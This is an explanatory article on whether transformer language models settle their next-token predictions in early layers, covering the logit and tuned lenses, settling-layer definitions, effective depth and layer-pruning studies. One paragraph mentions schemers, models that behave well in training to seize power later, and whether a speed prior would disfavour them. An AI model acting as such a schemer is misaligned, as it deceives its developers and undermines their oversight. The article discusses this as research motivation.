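# Does training push transformers to settle answers in early layers?

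## What does it mean for a transformer to settle an answer early?

Most large language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer processes text through a stack of layers, and after the last layer it gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Researchers can also decode a provisional prediction from the middle of the stack, and it often already matches the final one. In those cases the later layers still run, but the model's top choice stays the same. Some people suspect that training pushes models to reach their answers in earlier layers. Testing this requires a careful definition of "reaching an answer."

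### From tokens to a prediction

Language models work on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in an embedding matrix and passes it through the layers. Models usually have from about a dozen to more than a hundred layers, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026).

Each layer changes the vector by adding something to it:

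h(l+1) = h(l) + F(h(l))

Here h(l) is the vector after l layers, and F is what the next layer computes from it (each layer has its own F). Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. They describe it as a communication channel that does no processing itself, so what one layer adds stays there for all later layers to use unless one of them removes it.

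A layer has two parts. Attention brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron) then works on each token's vector separately. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (Csordás, Manning and Potts, 2025) describes the steps for the common pre-norm design. The layer rescales a copy of the stream, runs attention on the copy and adds the result a to the stream. It then does the same with the MLP and adds the result m. So F(h) is a + m, and the stream keeps its raw scale through every layer. After the last layer, the model normalises the stream once and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token in the vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

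A standard transformer runs every token through every layer once, so the amount of computation doesn't depend on how hard the next token is to predict. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) estimates that one additional token takes about 12d² + 2nd operations per layer, where d is the width of the residual stream and n is the number of tokens in the context. For a 32-layer model with a stream 4,096 numbers wide and a context of 1,000 tokens, that is roughly 6.7 billion operations, whether the next token is a routine "the" or the answer to a difficult sum. A model can do more computation on a hard question by writing more tokens before it answers. Some experimental designs also give certain tokens extra passes. In *Visual Enhanced Depth Scaling for Multimodal Latent Reasoning* (2026), for example, a small routing network picks out the hard tokens for this.

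Training starts from random weights. The model predicts the next token at each position in a very large body of text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next. In *LayerSkip*, Elhoushi, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024) write the usual loss as a function of the last layer's output and the correct token, with no term for earlier layers. Gradient descent calculates which direction of change in each weight, in every layer, would lower the loss, and moves the weight slightly in that direction. Most recipes add weight decay, which also shrinks the weights a little toward zero at each step. Developers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, which can be used to study how the model changed.

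### The settling layer

Because layers only add to the residual stream, the final vector equals the vector at any earlier layer plus everything the later layers contribute. Applying the unembedding directly to that earlier vector gives a provisional prediction for that layer. This method is the logit lens; the tuned lens adds a learned correction at each layer. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) calls the resulting sequence of predictions, one per layer, the prediction trajectory.

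Take an invented model with six layers and the prompt "The capital of France is". Suppose that decoding each layer gives this:

| Layer | Top token | Probability of "Paris" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | the | 0.02 |
| 2 | Rome | 0.10 |
| 3 | Paris | 0.40 |
| 4 | Rome | 0.35 |
| 5 | Paris | 0.60 |
| 6 | Paris | 0.90 |

"Paris" first leads at layer 3, loses the lead to "Rome" at layer 4, and leads again from layer 5 onward. The settling layer is the earliest layer from which the decoded prediction always matches the final one, so here it is layer 5. If settling also required a probability of at least 0.8, the settling layer would be layer 6, and the model would not have settled early.

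In symbols, if y(l) is the top token decoded after layer l and L is the last layer, the settling layer is

s = min{ l : y(k) = y(L) for every k from l to L }

The idea goes back to *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space* (Geva, Caciularu and colleagues, 2022), which calls the update that moves the model's final prediction into first place permanently a "saturation event". *Looking Beyond The Top-1* (Lioubashevski, Schlank and colleagues, 2024) formally defines the term and gives an example from GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model, in which "toy" ranks first from layer 44 onward. It counts a saturation event only if it happens before the last layer, whereas the formula above always returns a number, at most L.

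*Think Deep, Not Just Long* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar term, "settling depth", for a different quantity. It compares each layer's whole probability distribution with the final one using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a distance that is zero when two distributions are identical. The settling depth is the first layer at which the smallest divergence so far drops to a threshold, normally 0.5. The paper describes this as a strict notion of settling, but the running minimum can never rise, so a prediction that comes close to the final one and then moves away still counts as settled. On the six-layer example, with the divergence in bits, this rule gives layer 3, where the divergence is between 0.21 and 0.42 however the model spreads the remaining probability over other tokens. The setback at layer 4 doesn't change the result. The same trajectory therefore settles at layer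 3, 5 or 6, depending on the rule.

Such reversals happen in real models. When Elhoushi and colleagues gave a coding prompt to Llama 1 7B, which has 32 layers, the token "range" was already the top prediction at layer 7, lost that rank between layers 22 and 26, and then regained it to become the output. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) found that the top predictions at the first layer of Pythia-6.9B were mostly very common tokens, and that the model had replaced about 80% of those predictions by the final layer. If we count an answer as settled at the first layer where it ranks first, we will include some lucky guesses.

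The layer at which an answer appears to settle depends as much on the decoder as on the rule for calling it settled, so a reported settling layer means very little without both. *Lexical Reference Frames* (2026) follows one prediction through the 32 layers of OLMo3-7B with three decoders, sampling every fourth layer. The logit lens gives the final token from layer 24 on, a decoder called the Jacobian lens from layer 20, and the paper's own method from layer 16.

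Settling also doesn't depend on being correct, since the comparison is with the model's own final output. If the six-layer model had ended on "Rome", it would still have had a settling layer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) reports that a 12-layer model's final output was correct for only 39% of 204,800 tokens. For 53%, the tuned lens didn't rank the correct next token first at any layer. For the remaining 8% or so, the correct token ranked first at some layer but not in the final output.

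Finally, nobody can know the settling layer while the model is still running. *When Does Depth Help?* (2026), which applies the same formula to models that classify rows of tables, calls the settling layer a retrospective quantity because y(L) exists only after the full pass.

### Four claims that often travel together

Discussions of early settling tend to slide between four statements:

1. Predictions settle before the last layer.
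2. The settling layer moves earlier during training.
3. Training causes that movement by favouring shallow computation.
4. Such a preference is a speed prior, a bias toward solutions that take less computation.

Anyone can check whether a finished model's predictions settle before the last layer, without knowing how it was trained. This requires counting how often they do so over a large sample of ordinary text, and stating the decoder and the criterion used. A few striking prompts are not enough, because the layer at which a prediction settles varies widely between tokens. In *Darkness Visible*, "Lincoln" is the top prediction after "Abraham" from the first layer, whereas "second" in a prompt about the speed of light reaches the top only at the last. A powerful enough trained decoder could also work out the answer from a state in which the model has not yet done so, and the experimenter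 would then be measuring the decoder. Belrose and colleagues limit this risk by training their decoder to match the model's own output instead of the correct next token. They also check that the directions in the residual stream that affect the decoder's output also affect the model's.

To test whether the settling layer moves earlier during training, one can run the same text through a series of checkpoints, using the same criterion and fitting a new decoder to each, and compare the settling layers. *LensLapse* (2026), a browser tool, shows what this looks like for a single prompt, with a grid of top tokens by layer and position and a slider that steps through the checkpoints. A proper test would average over many thousands of tokens. It would also have to account for the earliest checkpoints, where a model may predict "the" for every prompt and so have a settling layer of 1. As the model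 learns to predict "Paris", its settling layer has to rise. The direction of the trend could therefore depend on the starting checkpoint, or on whether one counts only tokens that the model already predicts correctly. *The Convergence Gap* (2026) reports that models tuned to follow instructions stabilise later in the forward pass than the pretrained models they came from, so the settling layer may not move earlier in later training either. Kim and Lim (2026), in *Functional Depth Is Learned*, followed public checkpoints of the Pythia, OLMo and Amber models and found that the part of the computation that appears only when several layers act together grew stronger during pretraining. This is not a measure of the settling layer, but it fits poorly with the idea that training steadily makes depth less important.

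Even a clear shift toward earlier layers would not show what caused it. To show that training favours shallow computation, one would ideally find two solutions that fit the data equally well, one shallow and one deep, and demonstrate that gradient descent tends to reach the shallow one. Failing that, one could train pairs of models that differ only in a suspected cause, such as the strength of weight decay, and compare their settling layers at equal loss. Untrained models are an essential control. Lioubashevski and colleagues found that a randomly initialised GPT2-XL fixes its top-ranked tokens roughly in order of rank, much as the trained model does, so at least some of the pattern comes from the architecture.

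The loss does not obviously reward finishing early. If "Paris" has a probability of 0.90 after layer 6, the loss on that token is about 0.11 (using natural logarithms), whether or not the probability had already been 0.90 since layer 3. Any pull toward shallowness would have to come from the inductive bias of training, meaning whatever about training results in one solution rather than others that fit the data equally well. Elhoushi and colleagues assume that no such pull exists by default. They think ordinary models spread their computation across all the layers, so they add an explicit training term to get earlier predictions.

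Claiming that training has a speed prior is stronger still, because a speed prior concerns how much computation a model uses, and settling early saves none in a standard transformer. All 6.7 billion operations still take place. The layers above the settling layer may also improve the prediction. In the six-layer example, the top token is the same at layers 5 and 6, but its probability rises from 0.60 to 0.90, which cuts the loss from about 0.51 to 0.11. Evidence for a speed prior would require a measure of computation that can differ between two models of the same size, and a demonstration that training tends to produce models with lower values of it when performance is equal.

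Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue what their developers intend, care about this because of schemers, which are models that behave well in training only to gain power later. Schemers have to do extra reasoning, and *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) calls this burden "speed costs". If training favours less computation, it might therefore favour other kinds of model over schemers, a possibility that *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* also raises. Carlsmith describes two ways this could happen. The extra reasoning might take capacity away from the task and so lower the model's reward, or gradient descent might favour speed even where reward is unaffected. Only evidence of the second would bear on a speed prior as the term is used here.

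## At which layer do predictions stop changing in trained models?

In recent language models, the top prediction decoded with the logit lens usually stops changing in the last quarter of the layers. With another decoder, tested on two models of the same generation, it stops changing within the first fifth. The two decoders differ in how much of the remaining computation they do themselves.

### The logit lens

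The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post about OpenAI's GPT-2. Layers only add to the residual stream, so we can write the model's final scores in terms of the state after any layer l:

scores = Norm( h(l) + F(h(l)) + F(h(l+1)) + … + F(h(L−1)) ) · W

Here Norm is the final normalisation and W is the unembedding. The logit lens replaces all the remaining updates with zero:

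LogitLens(h(l)) = Norm( h(l) ) · W

The lens needs no training. It gives the prediction the model would make if every layer after l added nothing, an assumption that *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) states explicitly.

nostalgebraist ran the 48-layer version of GPT-2 on part of the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. Very early layers sometimes decoded to nonsense. Then came guesses that were wrong but sensible. After "model with 175", for example, the lens gave "million", and GPT-2 ended on a comma (the correct word was "billion"). By the middle layers the model had usually narrowed the options to a few candidates, though not always in the right order. Some tokens that look easy arrived very late. In a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice, GPT-2 correctly predicted the second "plasma", but the word reached the top only in the last few layers.

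The lens isn't guaranteed to work. Each layer could rotate the whole stream into new coordinates, and the lens would return gibberish even though the model's output was the same. The post offers two reasons why GPT-2 doesn't do this. Residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave the stream as it is, and weight decay penalizes several small changes less than one large one (two weights of size 1 add a penalty of 1² + 1² = 2, whereas one weight of size 2 adds 4). The second reason is a conjecture about training, and it predicts that a model will spread its work over many layers, not that it will finish early.

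The lens fits other models less well. Belrose and colleagues measured its bias by averaging its probabilities over a large body of text and comparing them with the averages for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the two was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, which means the lens gave a typical output token roughly a sixteenth to a thirty-second of its proper average probability. For comparison, Pythia 160M differs from the much larger Pythia 12B by only 0.0068 bits on the same measure. If the lens understates a token's probability this much, the token will become the lens's top prediction only in late layers, regardless of when the model settles on it.

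The lens has a different problem in BLOOM and OPT 125M, where its top token is often the input token in more than half of the layers. One cause is weight tying, in which a model uses the same matrix to embed and unembed tokens. The residual stream begins as the input token's embedding, so unembedding it with the same matrix tends to return that token. *Lexical Reference Frames* reports that, at the embedding, the logit lens returns the input token at most positions in SmolLM3-3B, which ties its matrices, but almost never in OLMo3-7B, which doesn't.

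In *Residual Connections and the Causal Shift*, Lys, Gripon and colleagues (2026) ran 1,000 sequences from Wikipedia articles through Gemma-2-2B, a 26-layer model, and counted how often the input token and the next token appeared among the lens's top five at each layer. The input token dominated the early layers. In one worked example, the middle layers decoded to unrelated tokens such as "AddTagHelper". The next token became dominant around layer 17, about two thirds of the way up, and the switch was similar in Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B. Weight tying can't fully explain why early layers decode to the input, because GPT-2 also ties its matrices and its early layers almost never did so.

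### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues corrected the logit lens in two steps. Real layers don't add zero on average, so they first put a constant vector b(l), learned separately for each layer, in place of the missing updates. The same feature can also lie along different directions at different layers, and a few dimensions with very large values can distort the reading (two of them appear at layer 4 of Pythia 12B). The second step is therefore a learned matrix A(l), which translates the layer's coordinates into those the unembedding expects:

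TunedLens(h(l)) = LogitLens( A(l) · h(l) + b(l) )

A matrix multiplication followed by adding a constant is called an affine map. The model's own weights stay frozen while the lens learns. If p is the model's final distribution and q is the lens's, training minimises the average over many tokens of

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. Training starts from the plain logit lens and takes 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each.

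The resulting predictions were less biased and closer to the correct text at every layer. *Darkness Visible* measured the gain in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the tuned lens ranked the correct next token first 19.0% of the time, compared with 10.8% for the logit lens. After the last layer, where there is nothing left to correct, both did so 39.0% of the time. The method also works on other architectures with residual connections. In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) trained tuned lenses for two recurrent networks, Mamba and RWKV, with similar gains. In Mamba, which ties its embeddings, even the tuned lens decoded the earliest layers to the input token.

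A lens might match the model's output by relying on features that the model does not use. To test for this, Belrose and colleagues searched the residual stream for the direction that most changed the lens's output when they erased it by setting it to its average value. They repeated the search at right angles to the directions already found, then erased the same directions in the model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model.

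They also tested whether the lens's prediction and the model's prediction shift in the same way when the model's internal state is changed. In Pythia 160M, they replaced the values along the ten most important directions with values from a different text. The shifts were more alike at later layers, and somewhat more alike for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

### Decoders that run ahead of the model

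Even with these checks, the tuned lens is trained to predict the model's final output, so it may do so at a layer before the model has computed that output.

Suppose that after layer 3, the stream for "The capital of France is" contains one direction that means "France" and another that means "a capital city comes next", and that layers 4 and 5 combine them to look up "Paris". The lens, which is an affine map, can produce "Paris" without this lookup by adding up scores. If the France direction adds two points each to "Paris" and "Lyon", and the capital direction adds two points each to "Paris" and "Rome", then "Paris" has the highest score, with four. The lens therefore outputs "Paris" at layer 3, although no layer has yet written it to the stream. The causal check would not detect this, because erasing the France direction would disrupt both the lens's prediction and the model's.

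This is a case of a more general limit on probes. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) states that a probe shows what information is available in a state, which the model may or may not use. *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) gives an example. The text in its experiments came from a hidden Markov model, a random process whose true next-token probabilities are known. Tuned-lens readings from the middle layers were closer to those probabilities than the language model's final output was.

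Belrose and colleagues saw something similar when they gave models a few worked examples with wrong answers before a new question. In BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the decoded answer peaked 40 to 45% of the way through the layers and fell to chance by the output, so some answers that were correct at the peak changed in later layers.

*Lexical Reference Frames* finds that the layer at which predictions appear to settle depends heavily on the decoder. Its own decoder sends an intermediate state through the model's remaining layers, but limits how many times information can pass between tokens on the way. With no limit, the decoder would finish the forward pass, and every prediction would count as settled before the first layer. With one round of attention allowed, its readings stayed on the final top token for the last 82% of the layers in SmolLM3-3B and the last 81% in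 OLMo3-7B, on average. The figure was at most 11% for the logit lens and the Jacobian lens, which replaces the remaining layers with an average linear approximation.

So the same predictions in the same models settle either less than a fifth or nearly nine tenths of the way up, depending on the measure. The early figure indicates how little further context the state needs. It is poor evidence that the model has finished computing the answer, because the decoder still runs all the remaining MLPs. The late figure is closer to what people usually mean by settling, since it requires the answer to be in a form that the unembedding can read. However, the logit lens will miss an answer represented in another form.

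### Where recent models settle

*Dancing Tokens on the Vocabulary Network from LLM Generation* (Hu, 2026) used the logit lens to apply the settling-layer formula to six open models of 7 to 21 billion parameters. Each model continued nine prompts about metallic glasses, machine learning and films. Tokens settled latest in OpenAI's 24-layer gpt-oss-20B, where 85% settled in the last quarter of the layers and the median was the 21st layer, 0.87 of the way through the stack. They settled earliest in Llama-3.1-8B, where 33% settled in the last quarter. In each of the other four models, more than half did. In most models, a small share of tokens settled much earlier than the rest.

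The decoded distribution narrowed well before that. Its entropy, a measure of how widely the probability is spread, rose with depth and then fell sharply around the middle layers, while the top token could still change. This agrees with what nostalgebraist saw in GPT-2, where a shortlist of candidates formed by the middle layers and their order was settled later.

Llama-3.1-8B's early settling is weak evidence that training on instructions or reasoning delays settling, even though it was the only one of the six models without such training (a base model). All the models generated text by always taking the most likely token, and in one run of 2,048 tokens Llama-3.1-8B fell into a loop and used only 45 different tokens, which made its text easy to predict. But gpt-oss-20B also repeated itself heavily and still settled late, so repetition may not explain the difference either.

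Results are similar for two other recent models on ordinary Wikipedia text. In *Lexical Reference Frames*, the logit and Jacobian lenses did not match the final top token at half of the positions until layer 35 of 36 in SmolLM3-3B and layer 30 of 32 in OLMo3-7B. The paper also reports that the logit lens becomes less faithful during training, which complicates comparisons between checkpoints.

### Effective depth in the Qwen2.5 models

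If models settle late, they might still settle at different depths depending on their size or on the problem. Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, looked into this with the Qwen2.5 family, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They estimated "effective depth" in three ways:

- **Cosine similarity.** This compares the direction of what a layer adds with the direction of the residual stream. A negative value means that the layer is erasing something, and a positive one that it is strengthening what is already there. Effective depth is the point where the average changes from negative to positive.
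- **Logit-lens KL.** Effective depth is the layer where the divergence between the decoded and final distributions falls below half of its maximum.
- **Top-five overlap.** Effective depth is the first layer where the lens's top five tokens share more than 30% with the final top five.

None of these is the settling layer. The first doesn't decode a prediction at all, and the other two can be met while the top token is still wrong. For the instruction-tuned models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, the results as a fraction of total depth were as follows:

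| Model size | Layers | Cosine similarity | Logit-lens KL | Top-five overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| 7B | 28 | 0.75 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 14B | 48 | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.96 |
| 32B | 64 | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that larger models use more layers but about the same fraction of their total. The cosine figures support this fairly well, but the two lens measures rise with model size, as the paper acknowledges. Much of that rise occurs between the 1.5B and 7B models, which have the same number of layers.

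Effective depth depends more on the choice of measure than on the choice of model. In the 64-layer base version of Qwen2.5-32B, effective depth on GSM8K is 0.73 by cosine similarity, 0.91 by logit-lens KL, and 0.94 by top-five overlap. The first two figures describe the same forward passes but differ by 11 layers. Someone could cite the first as evidence that the last quarter of the network only refines an existing answer, or the second as evidence that the answer isn't readable until the last tenth.

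One entry shows how fragile the KL measure is. The 1.5B model that DeepSeek trained on reasoning text from its R1 model has an effective depth of 0.07 on GSM8K, or the second layer of 28. The same model scores 0.75 and 0.89 on the other two datasets, and 0.86 on GSM8K by top-five overlap. Because the rule uses half of the maximum, a single early layer with an unusually high divergence could produce this result. The paper describes its two lens-based measures as somewhat unstable.

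Hu and colleagues also expected that training models to write long chains of reasoning might increase their effective depth. They compared Qwen2.5 models with the versions that DeepSeek had trained on R1's reasoning, and found no increase. For the 32B model on GSM8K, the reasoning version's effective-depth score was slightly lower than the base model's, at 0.67 against 0.73 by cosine similarity and 0.88 against 0.91 by KL. They attribute the reasoning models' better performance to writing more tokens, not to more computation per token.

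Harder problems made no consistent difference either. The base 32B model scored 0.95 by KL on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, 0.91 on GSM8K and 0.94 on AIME24, a set of high-school competition problems. Several other probes gave similar results. For example, replacing one token's vector with an uninformative average affected the answer much less in the second half of the network, and the drop came at about the same relative depth in every size of model. Skipping a layer in that half also had less effect.

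I don't think this shows that all tokens need the same depth. Each figure is a single number for a whole dataset, and even the solution to a competition problem is mostly routine words and symbols. A few tokens that needed many more layers would barely change the figure.

### Frequent words first, context later

Differences between tokens appear when researchers separate them by type. Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT2-XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama2-7B and Llama3-8B, using the openings of Wikipedia passages as input. In Pythia-6.9B, the ten most frequent tokens made up more than 75% of the top predictions at the first layer but only about a third at the final layer. Tokens outside the 1,000 most frequent were the top prediction in about 10% of cases at the first layer and about four times as often at the final layer. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to the early layers having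 little context, since the best prediction without context is a common word. Later layers replace most of these early predictions.

The lens could produce this pattern by itself. Even if a state contained nothing useful, the constant b(l) could reduce the lens's training loss by shifting every prediction toward the model's average output, in which words like "the" rank highest. The logit lens has no such constant, and its early-layer predictions are mostly rarer tokens.

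Gupta and colleagues ran two tests of this. They compared the average probability of each token under the tuned lens with its average in the final output, and the two matched even at early layers. This is weak evidence, since a lens that ignored the state and always returned the average output would also match perfectly. In a better second test, they retrained the lens for Pythia-6.9B with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top token in early layers. So the pattern isn't just a result of how often the lens saw that word in training. The early states may still be uninformative, and the guess may come more from the lens than from the model.

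In the first of three case studies of the later refinement, the models answered multiple-choice and classification questions after seeing four examples. The valid options, such as A, B, C and D, rose to the top ranks in roughly the first half of the network, and the top-ranked option then changed among them in the second half. An experiment that didn't use the lens supports this. The researchers took the state at the answer position from a sentiment question, whose answers are "positive" and "negative", and inserted it at the same layer while the model was answering a question with lettered options. The model still answered with a letter after an early insertion, but answered "positive" or "negative" after a late one. The tuned lens predicted the layer where the answers switched well in three of the models but not in Llama3-8B.

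The second case study looked at facts that the models recalled correctly. In Pythia-6.9B, which has 32 layers, one-token answers first became the model's top prediction at about layer 15 on average. For three-token answers such as "New York City", the model needed fewer layers once it had the first token. The first token became the top prediction at about layer 27, the second at layer 20 and the third at layer 12.

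In the third, determiners such as "the" first reached the top rank at around layer 5 in Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B, whereas nouns, verbs and adjectives took until nearly layer 20. A token could lose the top rank after first reaching it, but the order was similar when the researchers recorded the last time a token moved into that rank. Lucky guesses may explain much of the result for determiners, since the lens tends to output "the" at layer 1 anyway. A lucky guess is much less likely for the third token of "New York City", which is not a default output.

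### How early is "early"?

By the strictest common measure, the layer after which the logit lens's top token never changes, predictions usually settle only a few layers before the end. In the five dense models in Hu's *Dancing Tokens*, the layers above the average settling layer held 7 to 24% of the parameters. In most of the Qwen2.5 models, cosine similarity shows that layers switch from erasing to strengthening at around 60 to 75% of depth, but this is a change in what the layers do, and the answer may not be readable yet. With the tuned lens, some common words are readable within the first fifth of the network, and many content words only after the middle. The decoder in *Lexical Reference Frames* gives the earliest figure, below 20% of depth on average, but it runs the rest of the model to produce its readout.

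## What do the later layers do once the answer can be read?

Once a decoder can read an answer, the later layers may still adjust or replace it, and they may also compute results that the model uses for later tokens. Researchers test what late layers contribute by skipping, deleting or reordering them. This often has very little effect on multiple-choice exam scores, but it badly hurts performance on arithmetic and code.

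### Reading a halfway result

In *off-by-one addition*, a readable answer could be premature. A prompt gives sums such as "1 + 1 = 3" and "2 + 2 = 5" and ends with 3 + 3, so the answer that fits the pattern is 7. According to *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), language models do this task in two steps, and the second uses the result of the first. A decoder that returned 6 partway through the layers would be reading a correct intermediate result, but a model that stopped there would give the wrong answer.

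The number of layers between the first correct reading and the settled answer also depends on the prompt. In *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models*, Kongmanee (2025) applied the logit lens to questions about a set of documents, only one of which held the answer. The correct token usually reached the top rank in the middle or later layers. It then took more layers to settle when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt than when it came first or last.

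### Skipping one layer at a time

Csordás and colleagues measured directly how much layers depend on each other, mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. They ran ten GSM8K problems through the model and recorded the residual stream. They then ran the same text again without layer s, so that h(s+1) = h(s), and compared what each later layer l added to the stream:

change(s, l) = ‖u(l) − u′(l)‖ / ‖u(l)‖

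Here u(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) is the update that layer l normally adds, u′(l) is its update when layer s is missing, and the bars denote vector length. A value of 0 means that removing layer s doesn't change layer l's update. A value of 1 means that the change is as large as the normal update. For each pair of layers, they kept the highest value over all tokens and prompts, because a late layer might matter only occasionally.

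Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed what later layers added. Skipping one in the second half changed those additions much less but affected the output probabilities about as strongly. Csordás and colleagues infer that the late layers do important work on the prediction but mostly don't build on one another.

A second version of the experiment skipped the layer only for tokens up to a random position in the text and measured the effect only on the tokens after it. Layers in the second half of the network had almost no effect on later computation, apart from a few at the very top, and they affected later predictions much less than layers in the first half did. So the late layers seem to refine the prediction for the current token without producing results that later tokens reuse.

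Part of this drop in influence is unavoidable in a transformer. A token's state after layer l can reach later tokens only through attention in the layers above l, so its influence on them must fall to zero after the last layer. But that doesn't explain why the influence is already so low just above the middle of Llama 3.1 70B, where almost 40 layers remain.

The 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and the instruction-tuned 70B model gave similar results. The models did not shift computation to later layers for problems with more reasoning steps. *From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) found the same weak late layers in protein language models, which learn from amino-acid sequences instead of text. In the ESM2 family, the contrast between early and late layers was clear in models with 150 million parameters or more.

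Qwen 3 32B is an exception. Its early layers hardly build on what the model has computed for previous tokens. It starts combining information across tokens only around layer 40 of 64, and a single layer then brings in most of that information. Late layers still have less effect on future predictions, but the second half of the model does much more than polish.

### Matching a shallow model to a deep one

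If late layers mostly refine, a deeper model might simply refine in smaller steps. To test this, Csordás and colleagues compared two Qwen2.5 models, one with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers, the other with 14 billion and 48 layers. For every pair of layers they trained a linear map M to predict the large model's state from the small model's state, and measured the relative error:

error(l, m) = ‖h_large(l) − M · h_small(m)‖ / ‖h_large(l)‖

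The comparison required 28 × 48 = 1,344 maps, one for each pairing of a layer in the small model with a layer in the large one. Layers matched best at the same relative depth, so layer 24 of 48 corresponds to roughly layer 14 of 28. If the large model had done the small model's work in its first 28 layers and then something new, layer 14 of one would have matched layer 14 of the other, and the large model's last 20 layers would have been hard to predict. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the deeper model spreads the same kind of computation over more layers.

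This is weaker evidence than the skipping experiments. It comes from one pair of models, which also differ in width. Both models start from the same tokens and end with a prediction of the next one, so their first and last layers would tend to match anyway. The large model could also be doing new computation in the part of its state that the maps fail to predict. Extra depth does seem to help, since deeper models scored better across 132 base models on a public leaderboard, even after Csordás and colleagues controlled for width.

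### Removing layers for good

Earlier work had asked how many layers a model could lose altogether. Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, looked for the block of n consecutive layers that changed the direction of the residual stream least. Their measure was the angular distance between the stream before and after the block:

d = (1/π) · arccos( h(l) · h(l+n) / (‖h(l)‖ ‖h(l+n)‖) )

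The distance is 0 if the two states point the same way and 0.5 if they are at right angles. After deleting the block with the smallest distance, the researchers usually "healed" the model with a short round of fine-tuning on web text. The best block to delete was generally deep in the network, but the final layer was almost always too important to delete.

The pruned models' accuracy on MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options each, stayed nearly flat as more layers were removed, then dropped abruptly to the 25% expected from guessing. The drop came after about 45 to 55% of the layers were removed in Llama 2 models, 35% in Mistral 7B, 25% in Phi-2 and 20% in the Qwen models.

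In the healed models, the loss on ordinary text rose slowly and steadily with each layer removed, with no jump where MMLU accuracy collapsed. So layers that contributed nothing to the MMLU score had still been improving next-token predictions. A model gets an MMLU question right if it ranks the correct letter above the other three, and its probability estimates can get worse without changing which letter ranks first.

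The exam format doesn't fully explain these results, however. HellaSwag is also multiple choice, yet Llama-2-70B's score on it fell with any amount of pruning, as did its score on GSM8K. Answer length doesn't explain the drops either, because accuracy again stayed flat at first as layers were removed on a version of MMLU in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. Gromov and colleagues suggest that shallow layers store knowledge while deeper ones matter for reasoning, and describe the evidence for this as initial.

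More recent work has made the damage easier to locate. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from several models and fine-tuned what was left on answers written by the original model. Llama-3.1-8B kept nearly 90% of its performance on multiple-choice tests but only 63.4% on tasks where it had to write out an answer. Even when they fine-tuned all the weights on GSM8K's own training problems, the pruned models fell well short of the originals:

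| Model | Original GSM8K accuracy | Best accuracy after pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 89.4% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.3% | 51.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1% | 11.3% |

They also removed single layers and gave the model 200 problems like "What is (7 + 5) - 6?", checking only the first token of the answer. Removing one layer near the middle of Llama-3.1-8B sharply reduced accuracy, so pruning damages the arithmetic itself and not just the model's ability to write a long solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing layer 23 of 28 led to many more unmatched parentheses in code. Most single-layer removals barely reduced the quality of news summaries.

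This is compatible with the finding that late layers barely affect later tokens, because Csordás and colleagues held the text fixed. When a model generates its own text, a wrong digit or a missing parenthesis becomes part of the input for everything that follows. A late layer can therefore matter a great deal to the rest of a solution even if its internal results have no direct effect on the computation at later tokens.

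### Stages of inference

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models. Without fine-tuning, the models kept 72 to 95% of their original prediction accuracy, but removing or moving the first layer was catastrophic, as was swapping the last two layers in Pythia. Swapping middle layers did less harm than deleting them, which suggests that their exact order isn't critical. Because the effects of deletion varied with depth, they proposed that models process text in stages.

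Lad and colleagues describe four stages, with blurred boundaries:

1. Detokenization, in which the first layers combine word fragments into whole words and names.
2. Feature engineering, in which the model works out properties of the text but makes little progress toward a prediction that the logit lens can read.
3. Prediction ensembling, from about halfway, in which many neurons each push up the scores of likely tokens, somewhat like votes.
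4. Residual sharpening, in which the last layers remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities.

The evidence for the last two stages comes from individual MLP neurons. Multiplying a neuron's output weights by the unembedding shows which tokens it promotes or suppresses. Neurons that strongly promote certain tokens appear around the midpoint of the network and are most common about 85% of the way through. In the last few layers, neurons that suppress tokens outnumber them.

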